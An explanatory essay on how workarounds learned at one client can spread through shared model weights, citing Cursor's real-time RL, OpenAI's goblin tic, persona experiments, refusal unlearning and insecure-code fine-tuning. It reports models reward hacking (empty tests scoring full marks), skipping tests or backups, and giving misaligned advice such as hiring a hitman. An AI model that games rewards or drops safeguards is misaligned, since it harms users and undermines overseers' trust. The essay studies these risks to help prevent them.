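# How local workarounds can become general traits when an AI model learns from its deployments

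## How one client's exception can reach every user of a model

A large language model is a program that produces text, code or commands by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, billions of numbers that training has adjusted. A company that sells access to a model normally loads a single set of weights onto many machines, so that thousands of copies can work at once for different clients. Clients are the organisations and individual users under whose rules a copy works. Because the copies share the same weights, one update to those weights changes all of them.

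Many copies of a model now work as agents that read files, run commands and carry out tasks with many steps. At some clients they use workarounds, which are departures from normal procedure that get the task done but are acceptable only because of some fact about that client. If the AI company then trains the model on records of this work, the model can start using the same workaround at clients where that fact doesn't hold. How far this happens depends partly on where the company stores the lesson.

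### Prompt, memory and weights

A copy has no information about its client beyond what its input contains. That input usually opens with a system prompt, in which the operator sets out the copy's role and rules. Coding agents also load a context file, such as AGENTS.md, where developers keep project instructions alongside their code. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,303 of these files from 1,925 code repositories and found test procedures in 75.9% of the files. Developers kept adding to them in small steps and seldom deleted anything. A developer can therefore record a lesson from last week's work as one more line in the file, which every later session on that project will load.

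A lesson can also go into an external memory, a store of notes outside the model that software searches for relevant entries to add to the prompt. Or it can go into the model's weights through further training. Fine-tuning continues an existing model's training on a smaller, more specific set of data, typically examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model's own outputs are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Transcripts, ratings and written notes can all be used in either method, and any such material from real use is a deployment lesson. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) similarly divides the field into agents that use their coding experience to update their assets, their architecture or their model parameters.

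Where a lesson is stored determines whom it affects. A line in one client's context file affects that client's sessions and stops working when someone deletes it. A note in a memory affects everyone who shares that memory. A change to shared weights affects every client and can't be removed by deleting a line.

Companies still have a reason to store what a model learns in its weights, because the other places can work badly. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sits behind an ordinary chat interface, saves each session with a score, and trains a small add-on to the weights while the model keeps working. The paper tests it on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which had to follow complicated rules in its system prompts while a second model, posing as the user, tried to persuade it to break them. Without adaptation, it followed the rules 27.2% of the time. With examples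 from earlier sessions in its prompt, it followed them 24.1% of the time. The best training method raised this to 75.2%, and the model also lost less of what it had already learned. The test covered one small model on one adversarial task with 100 scenarios, and a larger model may well make better use of examples in its prompt. Still, a company that saw a similar gap in its own data would find it hard to avoid training the weights.

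### How Cursor trains on its users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, has described a working pipeline of this kind in unusual detail. It began with Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the scoring in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* with a simplified example. If a suggestion should appear only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it, Cursor can give 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, which is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. A model that maximises this score learns when to show nothing without an explicit rule. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users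 accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

In March 2026 Cursor announced that it was doing the same with Composer, its coding agent, under the name "real-time RL". *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the following cycle.

1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint, a saved version of the weights, to its users. Software in the editor turns their interactions into data.
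2. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments in which models read and write) from these sessions and distils them into reward signals. Daily Dose of DS, a site that teaches machine learning, gives as examples whether the user kept an edit and whether the user sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.
3. Cursor computes how to adjust all the weights in the light of that feedback, and applies the change.
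4. It runs the new version through its evaluation suites, among them its own CursorBench, to look for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new checkpoint, and the cycle starts again.

One round takes about five hours, so Cursor can ship several new versions in a day. Cursor keeps the rounds short because this type of RL works best on sessions from the model being trained, and each update makes the sessions already collected a little out of date. The signal is also noisy, and Jackson and colleagues write that it takes large batches to see progress. Large batches from a general product will tend to mix many clients' sessions in a single update.

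Cursor measured the gain with A/B tests, giving some users the old Composer and others the new one. The new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in users' code, its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no margins of error, but at Cursor's volume of traffic, changes of this size are probably real. The post also describes two occasions on which Composer learned to exploit flaws in the reward.

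No one in the cycle checks why a user was satisfied. A programmer who keeps an edit sends the same signal whether the agent tested it thoroughly or skipped the tests because another system would run them, and skipping them would shorten the programmer's wait. The signal becomes less precise as sessions get longer. When Cursor introduced the later Composer 2.5, it wrote that assigning credit for a reward to particular actions was becoming harder because sessions can now run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If a session ends well, every shortcut in it can be rewarded.

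According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on customer data from users who switch on Privacy Mode, but may train on the prompts, code and editor actions of those who leave it off. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on interactions from Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out, and it excludes Business and Enterprise customers. What the two companies' models learn from users therefore comes disproportionately from individuals and from organisations that never changed a setting, but the resulting weights can also serve paying enterprises. Jackson and colleagues are also exploring ways to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which could keep what it learns from one organisation from affecting others.

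### A skipped test suite

Suppose a coding agent works for a firm, Client A, and would normally run the project's test suite, a collection of automatic checks, before reporting a change as finished. At Client A the suite is slow, and the firm's release system runs it on every change before anything reaches customers, so the agent skips it. The programmer waits less, and nobody is worse off. The release system is the local reason for the workaround, the fact about this client that makes it acceptable.

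How much of that reason survives in a training record depends on whether and where someone wrote it down. If the system prompt or context file says that the release system runs the test suite and that the agent should not run it locally, a record that includes the prompt contains the reason in plain words. But context files mostly contain other things. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites a count in which 249 of 300 sampled repositories gave test commands, while guidance on test strategy, where such an exemption would belong, was much less common. A written instruction also doesn't guarantee that the agent acted on it. When Voria and colleagues compared instructions with 6,541 commits (saved changes to code) that agents had made, they found a sharp split between instructions that agents followed consistently and those they essentially never followed.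 So an agent that skips the tests in a project whose file permits it may not be doing so because of the file.

The reason may instead be in the client's software, on a release server that the agent never touches. The record then contains at most a hint of it, such as a configuration file whose name reveals the release system. Or the reason may be something a person knows but hasn't written down, as when the lead developer knows about the release system, sees that the agent ran no tests, and accepts the change without comment.

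GitHub's list of the data it may collect shows what a record looks like in that last case. It covers the outputs a user accepted or modified, the inputs and code snippets Copilot received, the code around the cursor, comments and documentation, file names and repository structure, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. All of this describes the work and the user's reaction to it. The record would include the developer's knowledge of the release system only if the developer had typed it somewhere.

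### Four lessons from the same record

Training on Client A's sessions could teach the model any of four things, and people arguing about whether exceptions "spread" go wrong when they confuse the four.

- A conditional behaviour: skip the tests when a later system will run them, and otherwise run them.
- An unconditional habit: skip the tests, whether or not anything else runs them.
- A broad disposition: treat safeguards as optional, in testing and in tasks that have nothing to do with testing.
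- Deference to local rules: do what the client's stated rules say, and follow the normal procedure where they are silent.

If Client A's rules tell the agent to leave the tests alone, all four produce the same output, so neither Client A's records nor any test that resembles Client A can show which of them the model has learned. Three other inputs can distinguish them. The first two describe the same ordinary coding task with no rule about testing, except that only one mentions a release system that runs the suite later. The third tests a different safeguard. The agent must alter a customer database, the normal procedure calls for a backup first, and no local rule changes that.

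| What the model learned | Coding task, nothing else runs the tests | Coding task, a later system runs the tests | Database change, backup expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional behaviour | runs tests | skips tests | makes backup |
| Unconditional habit | skips tests | skips tests | makes backup |
| Broad disposition | skips tests | skips tests | omits backup |
| Deference to local rules | runs tests | runs tests | makes backup |

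Each row has its own pattern, so the three inputs are enough to tell which lesson a model has learned if it follows that lesson consistently. Real models are less consistent, so a tester would have to run each input many times and compare rates.

The conditional behaviour is the lesson Client A's engineers would endorse. Deference to local rules is nearly as good for most purposes and leaves the decision to the client, but it is only as safe as the rules, because the model would also obey a careless client or an intruder who can edit the context file. The unconditional habit does damage at any client without a second line of tests. The broad disposition is the worst of the four, since it would appear where nobody had thought to connect the problem with software testing.

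### What averaging does to a lost reason

If the reason is missing from the records, one can calculate what an imitating model will do. Write x for the visible input, everything the record contains about the situation, and c for the local reason. A model that trains by imitation adjusts its weights to make the recorded actions as probable as possible given x. The best it can do is to match how often each action occurred among sessions that looked like x:

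p(skip | x) = Σ_c p(c | x) · p(skip | x, c)

Here p(c | x) is the share of such sessions in which the local reason takes the value c, p(skip | x, c) is how often agents skipped in those sessions, and the sum runs over all values of c. The local reason affected the recorded behaviour, but the model learns only the average across all the reasons, weighted by how common each one is.

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) proved the general version in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, for a student that imitates a teacher who has more information. They call the result policy averaging. In the proof, the average training loss for a fixed visible input is −Σ_a p̄(a) log q(a), where q(a) is the probability that the student gives to action a, and p̄(a) is the teacher's probability for that action, averaged over everything the student cannot see. This loss is smallest when q equals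 p̄.

Their example of the damage is a row of doors. The first has a combination lock and a prize of 1 behind it. The others are unlocked; one hides a prize of 2 and each of the rest a penalty of 2. The teacher knows which door hides the prize of 2 and always opens it. The student doesn't know this, so it learns to pick an unlocked door at random, and with four doors it loses two thirds of a point on average. Although the teacher never made a mistake, the student would have earned 1 by ignoring it and working out the combination. According to *RAIL* (2026), no such gap between teacher and student arises if the teacher's action depends only on what the student can also see.

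Suppose a company pools one million session records, 1,000 from each of 1,000 clients. At 50 clients, a release system runs the tests later, and the agents always skip them. At the other 950, nothing else runs the tests, and the agents never skip them. The records look alike except for whether the agent skipped the tests, so a model that imitates them skips the tests 5% of the time at every client. Over the next million sessions, it skips them in 2,500 of the 50,000 sessions where skipping is harmless, and in 47,500 of the 950,000 where nothing else will run them.

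The total number of skipped suites is still 50,000. A company that watched only the overall rate would see it stay at 5%, even though 95% of the skips had moved from clients that could safely skip the suites to clients that could not. The 50 clients with release systems are also worse off, because the model now runs their slow suites 95% of the time.

Keeping some of the reasons in the prompts reduces the problem roughly in proportion. Suppose 25 of the 50 clients state their reasons. The model can then learn to skip tests where it sees a reason, and the unexplained skips shrink to 25,000 among 975,000 sessions. The skip rate in sessions without a stated reason falls to about 2.6%, which still leaves about 24,400 sessions with no tests.

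The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the records look alike. Real sessions contain clues, such as programming languages, file names and a firm's own jargon, that a network can use in place of the missing reason. If those clues identified the right clients reliably, the skipping would stay with them, but less reliable clues shift some of it onto other clients with the same clues. Suppose 40 of the 50 skipping clients use a certain build tool, and so do 160 of the other 950. The model learns to skip in 20% of sessions where the tool appears and in 1.25% of the rest. Unprotected skips fall to 41,875, but 32,000 of them now occur at the 160 other clients that use the tool, where the rate is 20% instead of the even 5%. Any new client using the tool would also get the 20% rate.

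The formula describes imitation. RL can move a model away from the average because it reinforces whatever scores better. A habit that began at 5% can grow if it earns even slightly more reward than its alternative.

### The clinician's questions

The test suite is an easy example in one respect, because whether skipping is acceptable depends on a fact that someone could look up. Other exceptions depend on who the user is. A hospital doctor might ask a general-purpose assistant for the highest safe dose of a painkiller and mark down every answer that opens with warnings and a suggestion to see a doctor. Those ratings are fair, because this user doesn't need the warnings and permissive norms are appropriate. But the assistant might then give the same blunt answer to someone who is thinking of taking an overdose.

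The same four lessons are possible here. The model could learn to answer bluntly when the user is a clinician, to answer dosage questions bluntly for everyone, to drop caution on sensitive subjects in general, or to adopt whatever norms the user asks for.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's feedback but never reaches the model that learns from it. One example in the paper is a hypothetical college-admissions assistant whose customers are mostly well off and mostly prefer to see something other than information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Training on the pooled ratings makes the assistant mention the grant less, which is a slight convenience for the majority and a serious loss to the students who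 needed it. The paper also proves that the standard method ranks answers by how often people prefer them to the alternatives, without accounting for how much the people in the minority stand to lose. If clinicians ask most of the dosage questions, their ratings will determine how the model answers everyone who asks one.

This case is harder than the test suite because keeping the reason in the record solves only part of the problem. A model that learned perfectly to give blunt answers to clinicians and careful ones to others would in practice be blunt with anyone who says they are a clinician. Deferring to the user's stated norms has the same weakness. It is also less clear that the exception should stay local. A parent nursing a sick child at night may be better served by a plain number than by a paragraph of warnings, so some spread of the doctor's norms could be an improvement. Reasonable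 people will disagree about where this exception ends, whereas the tests have a right answer at each client.

### The argument in five premises

The argument for expecting workarounds to become general traits has five premises. It needs all five to support the conclusion that clients without the local reason for a workaround will encounter the behaviour anyway, and that the company will not notice in time.

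1. Lessons from deployment enter shared weights. Cursor and GitHub both train on user interactions, so for some widely used products this already holds. It fails for clients whose data the company excludes, and for lessons that stay in a context file or a client's own memory.

2. The local reason is lost on the way. This is a matter of degree, as the arithmetic for the 25 clients shows, and it turns on what records contain and on whether the model makes use of it. For a reason in someone's head the premise is nearly certain. For one in the system prompt it can be false.

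3. Training generalises the behaviour. A lost reason permits this without ensuring it, since a network might tie the skipping to Client A's file names and never do it elsewhere. Whether it learns a narrow habit or a broad disposition is a separate question again. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* leans on this premise when it warns that developers lose control over how a model generalises once it trains mostly on the job.

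4. Pooling does not wash the behaviour out. Most clients' records show agents running their tests, and one might expect the majority to drown the exception. In the imitation example the majority dilutes it to 5% and no further. Reward could shrink that remainder or enlarge it, depending on how users react to a change that nobody tested.

5. The company's tests miss it. Cursor checks each checkpoint for significant regressions before release, and a fault that appears in one session out of twenty is easy to overlook. If an evaluation suite contained 20 tasks in which the agent ought to run the tests, a model with a 5% skipping rate would get through all 20 without a single skip about 36% of the time. It takes roughly 90 such tasks to have a 99% chance of seeing even one, and then someone still has to recognise it as more than a stray error. An evaluation that grades only the finished code may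 not register the skip at all.

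## Habits that appear outside the setting where they were rewarded

In the simplest case, a lesson spreads when the same behaviour appears in places where nobody rewarded it. In the testing example, the agent would skip the test suite at a client that has no release system. The fullest public record of this in a commercial product concerns ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, which OpenAI noticed were becoming more frequent in late 2025.

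### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, posted on 29 April 2026, reports that after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which didn't look alarming at the time.

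The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. This option added a system prompt that told the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to undercut pretension with playful language. "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions.

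OpenAI had used RL to train the model to play the Nerdy personality, with a reward signal meant to encourage that style. To find out why the model was mentioning goblins, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare RL training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out immediately. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it unintentionally gave higher scores to the outputs with those words.

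The reward explains why the model mentioned goblins under the Nerdy prompt but not why it mentioned them elsewhere, because training applied the reward only when the prompt was present. So OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Some of the rewarded answers contain the tic, so the model produces it more often. The company then uses some of the model's outputs as fine-tuning examples, which makes the tic still more common. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Further searching identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tic words too, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

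In March 2026 OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI's staff noticed this as soon as they tried the model in Codex, and the company added a line to Codex's instructions forbidding talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) posted the wording a day before OpenAI published its explanation.

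Retiring the personality reduced mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it could not change what had already entered the next model's weights and training data.

### How far the habit leaked

In OpenAI's figures, "Nerdy" responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, 26.7 times their proportional share. The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%, or 0.34 times their share. A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as a response from the rest.

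OpenAI published no absolute rates, so this example uses an invented total. If a million responses contained 3,000 mentions of goblins, about 2,000 would fall in the 25,000 Nerdy responses, or 8 per hundred. The other 1,000 would be spread over the remaining 975,000 responses, or about 1 per thousand. On this reading, the habit spread to other settings but stayed mostly where OpenAI had rewarded it.

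The finding about proportions suggests the opposite. If mentions grew by nearly the same factor with and without the prompt, training did very little to confine the habit to the Nerdy setting. For example, if training multiplied both rates by ten, Nerdy responses went from 0.8 to 8 goblins per hundred and other responses from 0.1 to 1 per thousand, so the 78-fold gap existed before training. This is quite possible, because a prompt that asks for playfulness should bring out more goblins even in a model without this training, and people who choose a nerdy personality may well talk more about fantasy games. The factor of 78 therefore reflects the prompt and the users as well as the reward, and is a poor measure of how well training confined the habit. The two findings are also only roughly comparable, because one comes from live traffic and the other from samples taken during training.

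Which reading matters more depends on the behaviour. A stray mention of a goblin in one answer per thousand matters little, but skipping the backup in one database change per thousand would be a serious fault, even if the rate were 78 times higher at the client where skipping it was harmless.

### What OpenAI could and could not establish

Only OpenAI could inspect its reward scores, its fine-tuning data and samples from each stage of training. Its counts are easy to believe, and there is some independent support for the rise in creature words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post from just before OpenAI's explanation, quotes Arena, a site where people try out many companies' models. Arena had plotted GPT models' use of creature words over time in its own traffic, where no instruction suppressed them, and confirmed the pattern.

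The same post shows how little an outsider could learn by asking the model questions. In about an hour of single-turn prompts, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times it was asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins in ten replies about fantasy and adventure. The post presents this as evidence against the goblins being a by-product of training on human feedback, and favours coding personas as the trigger. A link added afterwards leads to OpenAI's post, which had just traced the goblins to a reward.

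OpenAI's evidence for what caused the habit is weaker than its counts of how often the habit appeared. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the Nerdy reward and compare the results. OpenAI reports no such test and writes only that the evidence "suggests" transfer from the personality training. The reward also can't be where the habit began, because RL can only reinforce what a model already produces occasionally. Ace Linguist (2026), a blogger, found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o chat from November 2024, a year before GPT-5.1. This is an anecdote from one person's chat history, but OpenAI concedes that the pattern may have started earlier.

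The post also doesn't establish whether the goblins reached GPT-5.5 through the Nerdy reward, if that was still part of the model's training, or through the reused outputs. The difference matters to a company that wants to prevent a similar spread, because filtering the fine-tuning data would only stop the reused outputs. It would also help to know whether those outputs kept the Nerdy prompt. If they didn't, the next model was imitating Nerdy answers with nothing in the input to explain them, which is the same averaging problem as in the skipped test suite example.

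Published cases are also subject to a selection effect, because a company is more likely to publish a funny fault than an embarrassing one. *the goblins are the paperclips*, an essay on the episode, argues that OpenAI noticed the leak only because it was a single noun, which a text search can find. A change in how often a model calls its tools would be much harder to spot. The essay adds that such leaks are probably far more common than the ones people notice. That may be right, but nobody has counted them.

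### The same habit under controlled conditions

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, to run the kind of comparisons that OpenAI's post lacks. They had a model answer 10,000 ordinary user requests under an instruction to always include a goblin, and kept the answers that did. They then fine-tuned copies of each model on these answers. The copies differed only in the system prompt placed before every training example. The researchers then counted goblins in the copies' answers under the training prompt and under other prompts.

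How far the habit spread depended heavily on the training prompt. After training under "You are a helpful assistant", Llama mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under the others. For Qwen, the figures were 56.0% and 39.4%. When the training prompt was more distinctive, the habit barely spread. Averaged over three such prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of answers under the training prompt and 0.4% elsewhere.

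Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close the training prompt is to the model's default persona, which is how it behaves without a system prompt. They measured closeness by averaging the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts under each prompt and comparing the averages. Across 15 prompts and four behaviours, learned behaviour tended to spread less beyond the training prompt when that prompt was further from the default, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The researchers use the distance to rank prompts and don't claim that it predicts how far a given behaviour will spread.

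One of their prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. A goblin habit learned under it stayed mostly there, at a rate 61.9 percentage points above the average elsewhere. This seems to suggest that OpenAI's goblin habit should also have stayed with the Nerdy prompt.

Training history may explain why OpenAI's models mentioned goblins outside the setting where they were rewarded for it. Zhao and colleagues trained some models to mention goblins in two stages, first with no system prompt and then under a distinctive one. These models mentioned goblins in 72.8% of answers under the distinctive prompt and 68.0% everywhere else. So a habit that stays local in a fresh model can spread almost completely in a model that has already had some training on it without a system prompt. OpenAI's reuse of goblin-laden outputs could have had a similar effect, although Zhao and colleagues used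 imitation and OpenAI began with RL on much larger models.

Earlier, unrelated training can also affect how far a habit spreads. When models that had already gone through goblin training learned to flatter users under a distinctive prompt, the gap in flattery between that prompt and the others was 7.4 points instead of 20.7. A product like Cursor's, which adds a round of training every few hours, accumulates many such earlier stages.

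### The part of the prompt that every client shares

A chat model receives each conversation in a fixed template. The system prompt comes first, then a marker that opens the user's turn, the user's message, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. Clients write different system prompts, but the reply marker is the same for all of them and comes immediately before the model's answer. If training attaches a behaviour to that marker, the behaviour carries over to every client's conversations.

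Zhao and colleagues used patching to find which tokens carried a habit. They ran a fine-tuned model on a prompt and, at a single layer, replaced its internal state at chosen tokens with the original model's state on the same input. If the habit weakened, those tokens had been carrying part of it. In the model that learned the goblin habit under "You are a helpful assistant", patching the reply marker reduced the goblins, while patching the system prompt did little. The reverse was true in models that had kept the habit narrow. For reward hacking, in which a model earns its score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, the reply marker mattered more than the system prompt in most models. In the one trained under the helpful-assistant prompt, patching the marker at one layer lowered the rate of reward hacking from 72% to 46%, so the marker carried a good part of the behaviour but not all of it.

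Marking training data with a client's name or number may not confine what the model learns to that client. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each of which opened with a system message giving the same session number. When asked general questions unrelated to finance, the model gave misaligned answers 57.1% of the time with the number present and 48.8% of the time under other prompts. No training example showed how to behave without the number, so nothing taught the model to treat it as a condition.

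Even when training ties a behaviour to an invented token, the behaviour can appear without it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), training tied harmful advice to a made-up quarantine token, but such advice also became more common under prompts that lacked the token but used similar wording, such as "quarantine mode".

### A penalty for changing everywhere else

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for producing the right answers under the training prompt and places no constraint on what it does under any other. Zhao and colleagues add one. Write f₀ for the model before training, f for the model during training, s₀ for the default prompt and x for a user's request. The quantity that training minimises becomes

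task loss + E_x[ KL( f₀(· | s₀, x) ‖ f(· | s₀, x) ) ]

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, averaged over many requests. It is zero when the model answers under the default prompt exactly as before, and grows as those answers drift. A version that uses less compute collects the original model's answers under the default prompt and mixes them into the training data.

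With either version, the rate of goblins under other prompts fell from 39–51% to 4–6%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly. The penalty applied only under the default prompt, but it also lowered the rate under many other prompts. Reward hacking under other prompts fell less completely, from 69.5% to about 10% in Qwen and from 87.1% to about 25% in Llama.

The method has a different effect in RL. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen on programming problems with a grader that accepted a test function written by the model, so an empty test earned full marks. After training under a programmer prompt, the model reward hacked in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that expressly forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under every prompt, including the training prompt, and accuracy stayed close to the unpenalised model's. Zhao and colleagues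 suspect that the penalty makes the exploit rare from the start, so RL seldom samples it and has little to reinforce.

That is welcome for reward hacking, but it would be a drawback for a legitimate workaround, because the penalty might stop the model from learning to skip the tests at Client A too. Imitation training, which showed the model the behaviour directly, confined it to the setting where it was appropriate.

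### Why a verbal tic is weak evidence about safeguards

The goblins show that a reward confined to one prompt can change what a deployed model does under others. They give little idea of how much a habit of skipping checks would spread, and an estimate based on them could be too high or too low.

Training rarely penalizes a stray mention of a goblin. It is more likely to penalize skipping tests, because other parts of a coding model's training probably reward careful work, and failed builds would count against the skips, at least where someone notices. But the shorter wait may keep earning reward even at clients where skipping tests is unsafe.

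Some behaviours also seem to spread beyond their training setting more easily than mentions of goblins do. When training used the same three distinctive prompts, goblins appeared in 0.4% of answers elsewhere, while reward hacking reached 27.0% and flattery, in the form of agreeing with a user's wrong answer, reached 46.1%. Some of that may predate the training, since Zhao and colleagues don't give the untrained models' rates beside these figures. Still, writing code to satisfy the visible tests is more like skipping a test suite than mentioning goblins is.

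Apart from a taste for whimsy, nothing about Nerdy users made goblins acceptable for them and wrong for everyone else. The case therefore can't show whether a model would learn the reason for a local habit when there is one.

### Removing refusals in one subject

The clinician who marks down cautious answers wants the model to drop a safeguard on one subject. The nearest experiment is in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025), published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026. Mushtaq and colleagues collected prompts on one subject that the model refused, then trained it to make those refusals less likely, without ever showing it a harmful answer. They did this separately for cybersecurity and for physical safety, on Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B, and measured refusals in seven domains. For bias and toxicity,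 an answer counted as a refusal if it avoided the biased or toxic content.

The table gives refusal rates in per cent, rounded, for the original models and after each removal.

| Domain | Mistral, original | Mistral, cybersecurity removed | Mistral, safety removed | Qwen, original | Qwen, cybersecurity removed | Qwen, safety removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 93 | 10 | 13 |
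| Physical safety | 94 | 64 | 37 | 98 | 91 | 18 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 | 100 | 95 | 62 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 71 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 42 | 42 | 33 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 | 32 | 32 | 25 |
| Sensitive content | 23 | 24 | 17 | 35 | 25 | 7 |

Removing cybersecurity refusals had fairly limited effects on other safety categories. Mistral lost 30 points on physical safety and little elsewhere, and Qwen's largest loss was about 10 points, on sensitive content. Removing refusals about physical safety weakened nearly every category. In Mistral, it weakened cybersecurity refusals almost as much as removing them directly did, and it made the model far more willing to give a biased answer about which of two people was probably a criminal.

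Part of the contrast in Qwen comes from the training method. The usual lightweight method, which trains only a small add-on, failed to remove Qwen's safety refusals, so Mushtaq and colleagues retrained all of its weights for that test and used the lightweight method for cybersecurity. They used the lightweight method for both tests on Mistral, where the contrast is just as clear. The effects of ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers spread in much the same way, so the spread doesn't seem specific to unlearning.

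Mushtaq and colleagues found a possible explanation for the pattern in the original Mistral model. At an early layer, its representation of cybersecurity resembled that of physical safety, which overlapped with its representations of all the other domains. Refusals tended to disappear together in subjects that the model represented as similar. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there were only two removals to compare.

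The paper calls the effect emergent misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example, although a fall in refusals is a mild form of it. Some of the fall was an improvement. On a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, Qwen's refusals dropped from 51.5% to 10.5% after the safety removal. Benign training can also reduce refusals. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026), training models to be more cooperative also made them comply more with harmful requests.

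The experiment reduced refusals further than a clinician's ratings would, pushing them as low as possible across a whole subject in models with seven billion parameters. Because no prompt told the model who was asking, the experiment tests how permissiveness spreads between subjects when the model isn't given a reason for it. It can't show whether a model would be permissive only with doctors.

Mushtaq and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by training on refusals from the other domains at the same time. In Mistral, this fully restored cybersecurity refusals, to 69.5%, but bias refusals recovered only to 56.5%, compared with 96.5% originally. In Qwen, cybersecurity refusals recovered to 55%, compared with 93% originally. The protective examples came from the same domains that the tests measured, so the results don't show whether the remedy protects a domain left out of training. A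 company using it would have to guess beforehand which subjects a clinician's norms might affect.

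## How narrow training can change a model's general character

When Mushtaq and colleagues trained a model to stop refusing questions about physical safety, it also refused less in nearly every other subject. But this was a change in one kind of behaviour across related subjects. A stronger claim is that narrow training can change a model's behaviour in unrelated tasks, so that a model trained to cut corners in code might also give reckless advice about money or marriage. The first evidence for this claim came from work on insecure code.

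### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026; first version February 2025), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 coding requests. Each answer in the training data was code with a security hole, with no other text. For example, when a user asks for a function that copies a file, the code also gives every account on the computer full access to the copy, and the user isn't told. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on coding requests it had not seen.

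The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, or what to do about a husband the user has had enough of. A second copy of GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. Coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment counted as misaligned. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers, but the fine-tuned model did 20% of the time. It suggested a hitman for the husband and told a bored user to look for expired pills in the medicine cabinet. When GPT-4.1, released in 2025, was fine-tuned the same way, the rate was about 50%.

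The 20% figure depends heavily on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the team picked the eight questions behind it afterwards, because they showed interesting behaviour. On a wider set of 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. This is the better estimate of how widely the model's behaviour changed, though even these questions are more likely than most conversations to draw out bad answers.

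The control experiments matter more than the exact rate. GPT-4o did not become misaligned after training on secure code or after training to comply with harmful requests, although the latter did make it comply with them. The same insecure code caused little misalignment when the users in the training data had asked for it, though later work has qualified that result. Betley and colleagues conclude that the model generalizes the intent implied by the answers.

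The effect is also stronger when a question resembles the training data. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers in every model trained on insecure code, including models that had seemed unaffected. Asking a coding agent what it would do as ruler of the world may therefore not reveal a change that would show up in its ordinary work.

### Two explanations for the breadth

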